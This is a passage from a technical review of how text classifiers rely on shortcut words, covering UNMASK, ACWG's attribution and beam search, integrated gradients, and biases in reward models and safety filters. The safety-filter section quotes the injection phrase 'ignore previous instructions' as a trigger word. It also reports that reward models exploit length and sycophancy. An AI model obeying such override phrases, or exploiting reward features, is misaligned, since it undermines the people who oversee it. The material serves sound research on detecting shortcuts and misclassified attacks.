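| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
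| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

How strongly a pattern is linked to a label in the data is a poor guide to how much a model uses that pattern. Word overlap has a modest odds ratio but a large effect on the prediction, and RoBERTa does not measurably use the fourth pattern, even though that pattern has a higher odds ratio.

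Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a case where a strong correlation does not lead to use, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They had only 27 pairs of texts to test. BERT's average fall was almost as large as it was for negation, and they put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at about one in three. The result is best read as leaving open whether BERT uses the pattern.

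On toxicity, both models used all ten rules that the filter selected. Removing words for racial, ethnic or religious groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. But GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment together, so each figure is an upper bound on one pattern's contribution. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, BERT no longer passed the test for interjections.

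The largest fall, 67 points, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Most people would consider these words relevant to toxicity, and in many comments they are label-deciding words. UNMASK shows that BERT depends on them so heavily that its predicted probability of toxicity falls sharply when they are removed, even if the comment is still toxic, but this doesn't mean a classifier should ignore insults.

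### The null result on sentiment

UNMASK found no pattern that BERT used to classify sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (short excerpts) and IMDB (longer reviews). The filter selected ten rules for each set, of which five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test. BERT's probabilities changed by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB, and none of the changes was significant.

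All of the rules were lists of opinion words, such as "terrible" or "superb". Ravuru and Srivastava expected a null result because these words are part of what the task measures, which is why they correlate with the label. The result doesn't support their further claim that the models have learned to ignore such words, because the edits had to keep each review's opinion. A review that lost "terrible" still condemned the film in other words, and BERT still recognised this. Replacing "terrible" with "superb" would have been a very different test, because it could change the review's opinion.

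The result matters for remedies that researchers test mostly on sentiment. If an ordinary sentiment classifier relies little on shortcut words, a remedy has little reliance to reduce, and an increase in accuracy could come from something else, such as the extra training text. Researchers who credit the increase to reduced reliance need to show that the classifier relied on shortcut words before the remedy and relies on them less afterwards.

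But the null result comes from one training run of one model, and the search could easily have missed names. A director mentioned in 0.1% of reviews would appear in about five of the 5,000 texts, too few to pass the statistical filter. Eshuijs and colleagues found that planted names had a significant effect even at that frequency. Ravuru and Srivastava's result is therefore good evidence about common opinion words, but not about whether BERT relies on names such as "Spielberg".

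### Larger models, reward models and safety filters

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models rely less on shortcut words. They planted the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, adding it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They did something similar with short texts labelled by emotion. After fine-tuning each model, they tested it on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages over the labels, with 1 being a perfect score.

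| Model | Reviews, same pattern | Reviews, reversed | Emotions, same pattern | Emotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The larger Llama 2 model had the biggest fall on reviews and the smallest on emotions, though neither fall was statistically significant. Beer reviews give clearer evidence against steady progress. The models rated how the beer felt in the mouth, and the planted pattern was that the reviewer's opinion of the smell matched that rating. Reversing the match lowered the older 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.03 and the newer Llama 3 model's by 0.23, both statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also be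 better at picking up subtle shortcuts.

Those models are old now, and fine-tuning on planted patterns is a severe test. A large model that a developer only prompts for a label never trains on the developer's examples, so it can't learn coincidental patterns in them, although it may have learned others in pretraining. But developers do fine-tune large models when they turn them into reward models or safety filters.

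A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model typically learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, so using any feature that correlates with the preference can lower its training error. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists response length and sycophancy among the features that these models often exploit.

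Proving that a reward model relies on a superficial feature raises the same difficulty as with classifiers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues that correlations are insufficient because they can mix several features together, so it compares pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as more or less jargon at roughly equal length. It also collects human judgements of the pairs, because a change in the reward is a fault only if people don't value the change in the response. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six likely bias mechanisms after filtering with edited responses. It then adds one of the superficial features to a response that people had rejected, without changing the response's meaning or quality, and trains the reward model to keep ranking it lower. All three retrained reward models did better on two tests of bias.

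Some researchers look for the fault inside the reward model, much as Eshuijs and colleagues did in GPT-2. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) ranks neurons by how closely their activity correlates with a chosen spurious feature, then intervenes on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The ranking shows only correlation, so the intervention is needed to test whether those neurons affect the reward.

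Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK's search and filter on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the safety questions, when a prompt involved personal information, a response with a refusal phrase had 161 times the odds of being preferred. In mathematics, an offer to help solve the problem step by step had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected. For precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidates passed the filter.

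They didn't test a reward model, so these are links in the data that a model could exploit. Some may be legitimate, since refusing to disclose personal information is often the right response. The Focus result is also in the opposite direction to the length bias that reward models are often criticised for, so a model with that bias would lose points there.

The clearest cases of single trigger words come from safety filters, classifiers that block harmful text before it reaches a language model or a user. Some detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, often using phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that one leading filter misclassified a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack. They created 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three words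 that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. Four open-source filters classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly. Two other systems did well on them but were weaker at detecting real attacks.

Li and Liu also trained their own filter and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't contain an attack, so any token the filter flagged exposed a shortcut without the need to edit a text.

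Lek and colleagues tried newer filters on the same 339 sentences and found far fewer false alarms. Granite Guardian, IBM's filter, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. The comparison isn't a clean measure of progress, because these filters detect harmful content in general, while Li and Liu's open-source ones specialised in injection. On a different set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", the largest Qwen3Guard model was right on 80.2% and WildGuard on 77.0%. ShieldGemma's largest version was right on 98.0%, but it did very poorly on data that included harmful texts, so it may simply flag very little.

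Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the filters a tenth at a time. The estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 1 as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. In one example the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it to another part of the prompt could reverse the filter's decision. Their own filter compares how probable the whole text would be if it were safe with how probable it would be if it were unsafe. It flagged none of the 339 sentences, but wrongly flagged 12.1% of the harmless prompts with alarming words.

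*GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual review of its filter's errors. An opening such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered the filter even when the request that followed was harmless, and the filter also flagged some educational questions about sensitive topics. But a substantial share of the apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong benchmark labels, and in some of those cases flagging the prompt was defensible.

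## Scoring single words by attribution

Testing every combination of words in a text would take ACWG far too long, since a review with 100 different words contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Song and colleagues therefore first score each word by attribution, which uses a trained model to estimate how much the word contributed to a prediction. They then discard most words and keep only the high-scoring ones as candidates.

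In the simplest classifier, which adds up word weights, a word's contribution is its weight. BERT has no such weights, so many attribution methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one number in a token's embedding changes slightly.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the plain gradient can miss an input's effect on the output. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A classifier's output can be flat in the same way when its predicted probability is close to 1.

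Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the text with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text they use embeddings filled with zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, so that all the words grow from nothing to full strength together, and it collects the gradient along the way. The score for the i-th number in the input is

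IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95 and the baseline a probability of 0.50, the scores for the whole review total 0.45.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

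IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise developers to check this. Song and colleagues use 50 steps, following the guidance provided with Captum, a software library for attribution.

The zero baseline is an odd choice for text, because no sentence consists of all-zero embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues admit this, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the embedding of a completely unimportant word would approach zero.

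### When either word is enough

Suppose a review calls a film "wonderful" and "a masterpiece", and a classifier needs only one of these to be sure that the review is positive. Let a be 1 if "wonderful" is present and 0 if it isn't, let b do the same for "masterpiece", and let the output be

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

When both words are present, the output is 1. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is zero when b = 1, and the gradient for b is zero for the same reason. Deleting either word alone also leaves the output at 1. Both checks therefore give each word a score of zero, even though deleting both words lowers the output from 1 to 0.

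Integrated gradients handles this case better. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b both equal α, so the gradient for each word is 1 − α. Its average between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Each word therefore scores 0.5, and the total of 1 matches the full change in output. (The 50-step sum gives 0.49 each, because it takes the gradient at the end of each step.)

The scores still don't reveal how the words work together. Two other toy models give exactly the same ones:

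| Output | Gradient for each word | Fall in output if one word goes | Integrated gradients for each word | Fall if both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab (either word is enough) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ab (both words are necessary) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 (each word adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed interactions between inputs. Single-word scores can help identify which words to examine, but finding out which combinations matter requires changing words together. This is the best argument for ACWG's search over word groups.

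Attribution methods can also divide the credit in different, defensible ways. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and these are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first. A rival rule from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective, though they also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method. All of these axioms concern how to share out a change in the model's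 output, not whether a high-scoring word determines the correct label.

### How ACWG chooses its candidates

Song and colleagues first fine-tune a classifier in the ordinary way and compute integrated gradients for every token in the training texts. Each token gets a vector v, with one score for each number in its embedding. They reduce it to a single number by taking its length:

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

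They then average this length over every occurrence of the word in the training texts, rank the whole vocabulary, and keep the top 20%. A text's candidates are its words on that list. In their example of an "interesting and important film", "interesting", "important" and "film" are all candidates, so the filter is fairly loose.

Scoring a word by the length of its vector discards the sign. It is more common to sum the numbers in the vector, which preserves the direction of the word's influence and ensures that the scores add up to the change in output. The two methods can rank words differently. A word with the vector (0.3, −0.3) has a sum of 0 and a length of 0.42, while one with (0.2, 0.2) has a sum of 0.4 and a length of 0.28. In a review that calls a film "slow at first but wonderful", "slow" may push the output down and "wonderful" may push it up, yet both can get high scores by length.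 Replacing "slow" with "fast" would make the review more favourable, so it would not help produce an example with the opposite label.

Averaging over the corpus merges a word's different senses and contexts. "Free" gets one score for "a free book", "free of typos" and "I'm just glad it was free", although it decides the label in only some of these. Suppose a word scores 0.9 in ten texts and 0.1 in ninety others. Its average is 0.18, so it ranks below a word that scores 0.2 everywhere. If this keeps it out of the top fifth, the search will skip it, even in the ten texts where it matters most.

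The average also does not account for how common a word is. A director's name that has a large score in each of a few reviews can outrank an opinion word that occurs in thousands.

### Attention scores and loss gradients

In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) choose keywords by attention, the weights that control how much of each token's information flows into BERT's summary of the text. They normalise the weights within each document, add them up over all documents, and keep the words with the highest totals. On product reviews, this picked words like "watch" and "chips", while a method based on word frequencies picked "305" and "forerunner".

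A high attention weight shows that information moved from a token, but not that the information supported a label. Information can also reach the output by other routes. Because MASKER sometimes did worse than plain BERT in their experiments, Song and colleagues conclude that attention may not suit the task. This result is weak evidence, since MASKER also trains the classifier differently.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, use the gradient of the training loss instead. A token's score is the length of that gradient at its embedding, with no baseline and no path. For a classifier with two labels, where p is the probability of the correct label and s is its score relative to the other label, the size of the gradient is

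‖∇loss‖ = (1 − p) · ‖∇s‖

The factor 1 − p is the same for every token within a text, so it doesn't affect their ranking there. But when scores are combined across texts, one with p = 0.5 counts fifty times as much as one with p = 0.99 and the same ‖∇s‖, so texts that are difficult for the classifier largely determine the ranking. Choi and colleagues add up the scores over texts, as Moon and colleagues do, which favours common words, whereas ACWG avoids this by averaging them.

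Choi and colleagues also compared attention with loss gradients by masking the top-scoring word in each text and keeping the rest of the training the same.

| Test | Plain BERT | Word chosen by attention | Word chosen by loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews rewritten to reverse the label | 89.3% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| NLI pairs with a rewritten premise or hypothesis | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.2% |

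The gradient did better than attention on both, but the gaps are about the size of the variation between training runs. Attention did better in five of eight further tests on text from other sources. Neither method is clearly better, and the comparison didn't include integrated gradients.

### Can attribution find a planted shortcut?

Researchers can't check an attribution score against the truth in an ordinary classifier, because they don't know which words it relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) therefore added known shortcuts to the training data. They inserted tokens that occur nowhere in the original data into copies of real texts, and labeled the copies by those tokens alone. The copies made each training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the token affected the label only if a second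 one was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

They then confirmed that the models used the tokens. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, BERT averaged 99.9% after training on the mixed data and 50% after training on the original data. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows how often each method did so for BERT, where 1 is a perfect score. The last column gives each method's worst result across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

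| Method | SST-2, one token | IMDB, one token | Toxicity, one token | Worst of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of the text | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

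The plain gradient did best by a wide margin, even though integrated gradients was meant to improve on it. Increasing the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The baseline does matter, since the zero baseline that ACWG uses did worse than the mask token on seven of the nine combinations and tied with it on the other two.

These figures don't transfer directly to ACWG because Bastings and colleagues summed the entries of each integrated-gradients vector, while ACWG uses the vector's length, which they didn't test. For the plain gradient, using the length instead of the mean raised the score from 0.41 to 0.99, probably because positive and negative numbers no longer cancelled out. Dropping the sign may therefore help ACWG find influential words, even though it hides the direction of their influence. ACWG also only requires a word to rank in the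 top fifth of the vocabulary, which is much easier than ranking first in a text. In their ablation study, Song and colleagues removed parts of ACWG to see what each contributes but didn't try another attribution score, so how much this choice matters is unknown.

The ranking of methods also depends on the model. On an LSTM, an older network that processes words in sequence, integrated gradients with a zero baseline found the single planted token at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. The length of the plain gradient found it only 37% of the time on the toxicity dataset. The methods can also disagree about a single sentence given to a single BERT model. In a film review that mentions Eastwood, the gradient's length gave the name the highest score of any token, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied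 on names would learn little from these scores.

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts that always predicted the label, and they report a single training run for each model. Eshuijs and colleagues used a more realistic shortcut, actors' names planted in a small share of film reviews. In GPT-2, integrated gradients was worse than LIME and their own attention-head score at telling a planted name from a random one. Eshuijs and colleagues also counted how many strongly positive or negative words each method placed among its five top-scoring words in reviews without planted names. Integrated gradients found 16, while LIME and the attention-head score found 29 each. In a review ending "should be good already", integrated gradients gave its highest score to "ere", from Richard Gere's surname.

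In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) put a marker that matched the label before 80% of the training texts and tracked attribution during training. The marker's share of the total attribution peaked around the third of five passes through the data. The attribution score was the gradient multiplied by the embedding, a method that did poorly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests. Dhayalkar argues that attribution exposed the shortcut and accuracy on unmarked text did not, but that accuracy also gave some sign of it. At the third pass, it was 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points lower than in matching runs without markers.

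All of these tests ask whether attribution finds a shortcut that the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also asked whether it points to one that the model ignores. They worked with images. In one task, a hospital tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and a model had to estimate the age of the bones. They trained some models that relied on the tag and others that didn't, and confirmed the difference by adding the tag to new images. They then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. The results for integrated gradients were:

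| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog images, the maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Attribution maps from a related method did not lead participants to reject a model that relied on a planted signal, even when they had been told what kinds of signal to look for. Unlike a word in a sentence, a tag on an X-ray is visually distinctive, so false alarms may be more or less common in text.

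For ACWG, scoring a word too high is a less serious error than scoring it too low. The search replaces each candidate word and measures how the output changes, so a word that the classifier ignores should drop out, but a word that scores too low never reaches the search. A list of high-scoring words also can't represent shortcuts that don't belong to any particular word. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relies on the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

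### Causes or shortcuts?

Even a perfect attribution score would show only which words the classifier uses. In Bastings and colleagues' experiment, the best methods were those that ranked the shortcut first. Song and colleagues call their high-scoring words "candidate causal words". *DBR* (2025), which describes another method for making classifiers less dependent on shortcuts, also computes integrated gradients but labels the top-scoring tokens in each text "shortcut tokens". Moon and colleagues likewise treat their high-attention keywords as words that a classifier relies on too much. One method could therefore preserve a word that another would suppress in the same classifier.

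Attribution scores, like the word counts that Eisenstein discusses, don't show whether a word is a shortcut or is relevant to the task. Only someone who knows the task can judge that. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. "How many" scored highly for questions that call for a number, which makes sense. "Charles" scored highly for yes/no questions, and they recognised this as an undesirable correlation because they knew that a person's name doesn't make something a yes/no question.

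In the film review sentence "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", Choi and colleagues found that the loss gradient picked "celebrity", while a check they added picked "not". In a review that praised a film for turning "yet another sexual taboo" into something really funny, the gradient picked "taboo" and the check picked "funny". They warn that attribution can pass on a classifier's bias, and that a word like "Spielberg" might score highly as a result. ACWG has no check like theirs at this stage, and its search measures each replacement with the same classifier that produced the scores.

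## Searching for groups of words that change the prediction

Attribution gives ACWG a list of candidate words for each text. ACWG then searches for the combination of candidates that changes the classifier's output most when replaced together. In a text with several opinion words, each can look unimportant when replaced alone, so ACWG searches combinations even though replacing words one at a time would take less computation.

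### How the effect of one word shrinks

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimated how much opinion words affect the labels of Kindle reviews. A word's effect here is the difference it makes to the probability of a positive label when the rest of the sentence stays the same. They grouped the sentences by the surplus shown in the table, which is the number of other words with the same sentiment as the word minus the number with the opposite sentiment.

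| Surplus among the other words | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

The estimated effect of a positive word falls by more than half when positive words outnumber negative ones by two or more. For example, to estimate the effect of "excellent" in "This movie is excellent and marvelous", a researcher compares the sentence with similar ones that lack the word, but these still contain "marvelous" and are mostly positive too. A method that accepted only words with an effect of at least 0.3 would therefore reject many positive words in such sentences, even though the words mean the same there as anywhere else.

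These effects are on the label, but effects on the prediction shrink similarly. When Song and colleagues swapped only the most influential word in Amazon product reviews, which are long, the classifier's prediction differed from the original label less than 10% of the time.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and colleagues replace the average effect with two probabilities. For a positive word, they are:

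- **Probability of necessity:** given a positive sentence that contains the word, the probability that the label would be negative without it.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** given a negative sentence that lacks the word, the probability that the label would be positive with it.

For a negative word, the labels are swapped. Joshi and colleagues use the same two concepts more loosely when they call "not" necessary but not sufficient.

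Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, because each sentence in a dataset comes either with the word or without it. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, which for a positive word means that adding it never turns a positive sentence negative. Every sentence is then positive either way, negative either way, or positive only with the word. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, given the rest of the sentence. The share of sentences that are positive only with the word is p₁ − p₀, and the formulas that Cheng and colleagues prove simplify to

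necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Both are the ordinary effect divided by another quantity, but only one solves the shrinking problem. The probabilities in this table are made up.

| Sentence | p₁ | p₀ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" is the only praise | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| "Marvelous" is there as well | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

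When a sentence also contains "marvelous", "excellent" is hardly necessary, but it is nearly as sufficient as it would be without "marvelous". Cheng and colleagues rank words by a weighted sum of the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, and equal weights worked best in their tests. They also average sufficiency over negative sentences, where other praise is presumably rarer.

Negation breaks the monotonicity assumption, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Adding "excellent" after "hardly" can make a sentence negative. In that case, p₁ − p₀ is the share of sentences that the word makes positive minus the share that it makes negative, so the formulas give values that are too low. The formulas also require that, given the rest of the sentence, the word's presence is independent of what the label would be with or without it. This is doubtful for a director's name. If Spielberg's films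 are better than average in ways the rest of the sentence doesn't mention, his name will appear to affect the label.

Despite these problems, the method did well at identifying the words that decide a label. Cheng and colleagues tested it against a list that an OpenAI model had drawn up and people had checked. On all three datasets, it beat four methods based on average effects. It also produced classifiers that were somewhat more accurate on most reviews from other sources. But it still scores words one at a time, so it doesn't show which words would have to change together to reverse the prediction for a particular review.

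### How ACWG scores a group

Song and colleagues illustrate the search with "A interesting and important film". Replacing only "interesting" gives "A boring and important film", which contradicts itself and is a poor example of a negative review. Replacing both adjectives gives "A boring and unimportant film".

To test a group, ACWG replaces each of its words with an antonym, or with the mask token if the word has no antonym. It then runs the classifier on the result and compares the new output probabilities q with the original ones p. The printed score is

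score = ½ · KL(q ‖ p) + ½ · KL(p ‖ q)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

The sum runs over the labels k. The score simplifies to ½ · Σ (p_k − q_k) · ln(p_k / q_k). Suppose the classifier gives the original sentence probabilities of 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. If a replacement changes them to 0.80 and 0.20, the score is

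½ · [0.15 · ln(0.95/0.80) − 0.15 · ln(0.05/0.20)] ≈ 0.12

If it changes them to 0.10 and 0.90, the score is about 2.19.

Song and colleagues call this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but their formula is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. It would be about 0.03 and 0.43 for the same two changes. The error makes little difference to the search when there are two labels, because both measures increase as a probability moves further in a given direction.

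More seriously, the score, like the vector length in the attribution step, doesn't show which way the output moved. If replacing "slow" with "fast" in the "slow at first but wonderful" review raises its positive probability from 0.95 to 0.999, the score is about 0.10, nearly as high as it would be if the probability fell to 0.80. Counting only changes towards the other label would solve this.

### The beam search, step by step

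Beam search builds solutions step by step, keeping only the best few partial solutions at each stage. Song and colleagues set the number kept, called the beam width, to two and limit groups to three words.

1. Replace each candidate by itself and score the result.
2. Store the two highest-scoring words as groups of one.
3. Extend each of these with every other candidate, score the pairs, and store the best two.
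4. Extend those pairs in the same way, score the groups of three, and store the best two.
5. Rank all the stored groups and return the top three.

With invented probabilities, the search on the example sentence might look like this:

| Round | Words replaced | Probability of positive | Score | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | interesting | 0.80 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 1 | important | 0.85 | 0.06 | Yes |
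| 1 | film | 0.94 | 0.001 | No |
| 2 | interesting, important | 0.10 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 2 | interesting, film | 0.78 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 2 | important, film | 0.84 | 0.07 | No |
| 3 | interesting, important, film | 0.12 | 2.05 | Yes |

The search finds the pair of adjectives, which scores far higher than either word alone. But the third group it returns is "interesting" and "film", which produces "A boring and important" followed by a mask token. This is almost the same contradictory text the method was meant to avoid. A group needs no minimum score, so a short text with one good group will also yield weak ones.

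The published pseudocode has an error in the line that stores each round's groups. The line takes the intersection of the new groups with the results so far, which start out empty, so the search would always return nothing. Song and colleagues must mean the union. They also use the symbol L for both the maximum length of a group and the number of groups returned, which causes no trouble as long as both are three.

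A text with three candidates has only seven possible groups, and the search tries all of them. The search saves trials when the list is longer. For ten candidates, it needs at most 10 trials in the first round, 2 × 9 = 18 in the second and 2 × 8 = 16 in the third, a total of 44. Trying every group of up to three words would take 10 + 45 + 120 = 175. For 50 candidates, the search needs at most 244 trials, while trying every group of up to three would take 20,875.

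### What the beam can miss

The search is fast because it discards most words after the first round, which tests them one at a time. It can therefore discard a word that matters only in combination with another. The extreme case is the toy model in which either "wonderful" or "masterpiece" is enough for a positive prediction, so replacing just one of them changes nothing.

Suppose a review contains "wonderful", "masterpiece", "funny" and "Spielberg", and its probability of being positive is 0.98. Replacing "wonderful" or "masterpiece" alone lowers this to 0.97, while replacing "funny" lowers it to 0.93 and masking "Spielberg" lowers it to 0.94. The beam search keeps "funny" and "Spielberg". Every pair it tries in the next round contains at least one of these, so it never tests "wonderful" and "masterpiece" as a pair, even if replacing both would reverse the prediction. It could still test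 them together in a group of three, but only if it keeps a pair such as "funny" and "wonderful" after the second round.

The search only has to keep one word of a pair in the first round, because it then combines that word with every other candidate. A wider beam would make it more likely to keep at least one of the two, but would take more computation. Song and colleagues tested different numbers of groups and different weights for the contrastive part of the training, but they don't report results for other beam widths.

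### Earlier searches for minimal sets

In 2014, Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, described a search with a different purpose. They wanted to explain a classifier's decision to the people who had to work with it, such as managers at a company that keeps advertisements off pornographic web pages. Their explanation of why a document received its label is a set of words that meets three conditions:

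- All the words are in the document.
- Deleting all of them changes the predicted label.
- Deleting only some of them does not.

ACWG has no equivalent of the third condition. It ranks groups by score alone, so a group can include an irrelevant word without penalty. One of Song and colleagues' examples is a film review that reads "loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". ACWG returned three groups for it: "beautiful" and "loves", those two words plus "and", and those two words plus "something". Under Martens and Provost's definition, neither of the longer groups would count if deleting just "beautiful" and "loves" changed the label.

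Martens and Provost also start from single words, but their search keeps the sets it passes over. At each step, it extends whichever set has moved the classifier's score furthest towards the other label, so it can return to an earlier set if extending a promising one doesn't change the label. They prove that the first explanation found is as short as any for a classifier that adds up word weights, but this isn't guaranteed for other classifiers. When they ran an extra search for shorter explanations, it removed one word in fewer than 1% of cases, which is some evidence that a step-by-step search rarely misses a shorter explanation in practice. However, the extra search was limited, and their classifiers were support-vector machines, which are much simpler than BERT.

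Martens and Provost's results also cast doubt on ACWG's limit of three words. They tested their search on 25,706 web pages, allowing up to 30 words per explanation. With a linear classifier, the search found an explanation for 84% of the pages, and the shortest explanation for a page averaged 15.1 words. With a nonlinear classifier, the figures were 82% and 11.1 words. They conclude that the pages contain a lot of redundant evidence. The comparison with ACWG is imperfect, because replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" should change a prediction more than deleting it would. But a long review can easily contain more than three opinion words, and a search that stops at three may leave enough of them to preserve the original meaning.

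### Scoring interactions directly

Another approach attributes part of the model's output to a group of words as a whole. Integrated directional gradients (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) is one such method. Song and colleagues cite it for their attribution step, but the formula they use scores one token at a time.

*H-Sets* (2026) extends that method to image classifiers. It uses second derivatives to find parts of an image that interact, then scores the interacting sets using Harsanyi dividends, a tool from game theory. A second derivative measures how much the influence of one input changes when another input changes, so it can detect a joint effect that neither input shows alone. The dividend of a pair of words is the pair's value minus the value of each word by itself. In the toy model where either word is enough, the dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is negative because the words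 are redundant. If both words are necessary, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If each word adds half, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in all three cases.

A method like this might find the pairs that beam search discards, but the number of combinations is again the difficulty. *H-Sets* describes game-theoretic methods that go through every subset as impractical for images. They may be practical for short reviews, which have far fewer words than an image has pixels. A dividend would still describe only how the classifier uses the words.

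### A search can inherit the classifier's bias

The main objection to ACWG follows from how it scores groups:

1. The score measures how far a replacement moves the output of a trained classifier.
2. If that classifier relies on a shortcut word, replacing the word will move its output.
3. A group that contains a shortcut word can therefore get a high score.
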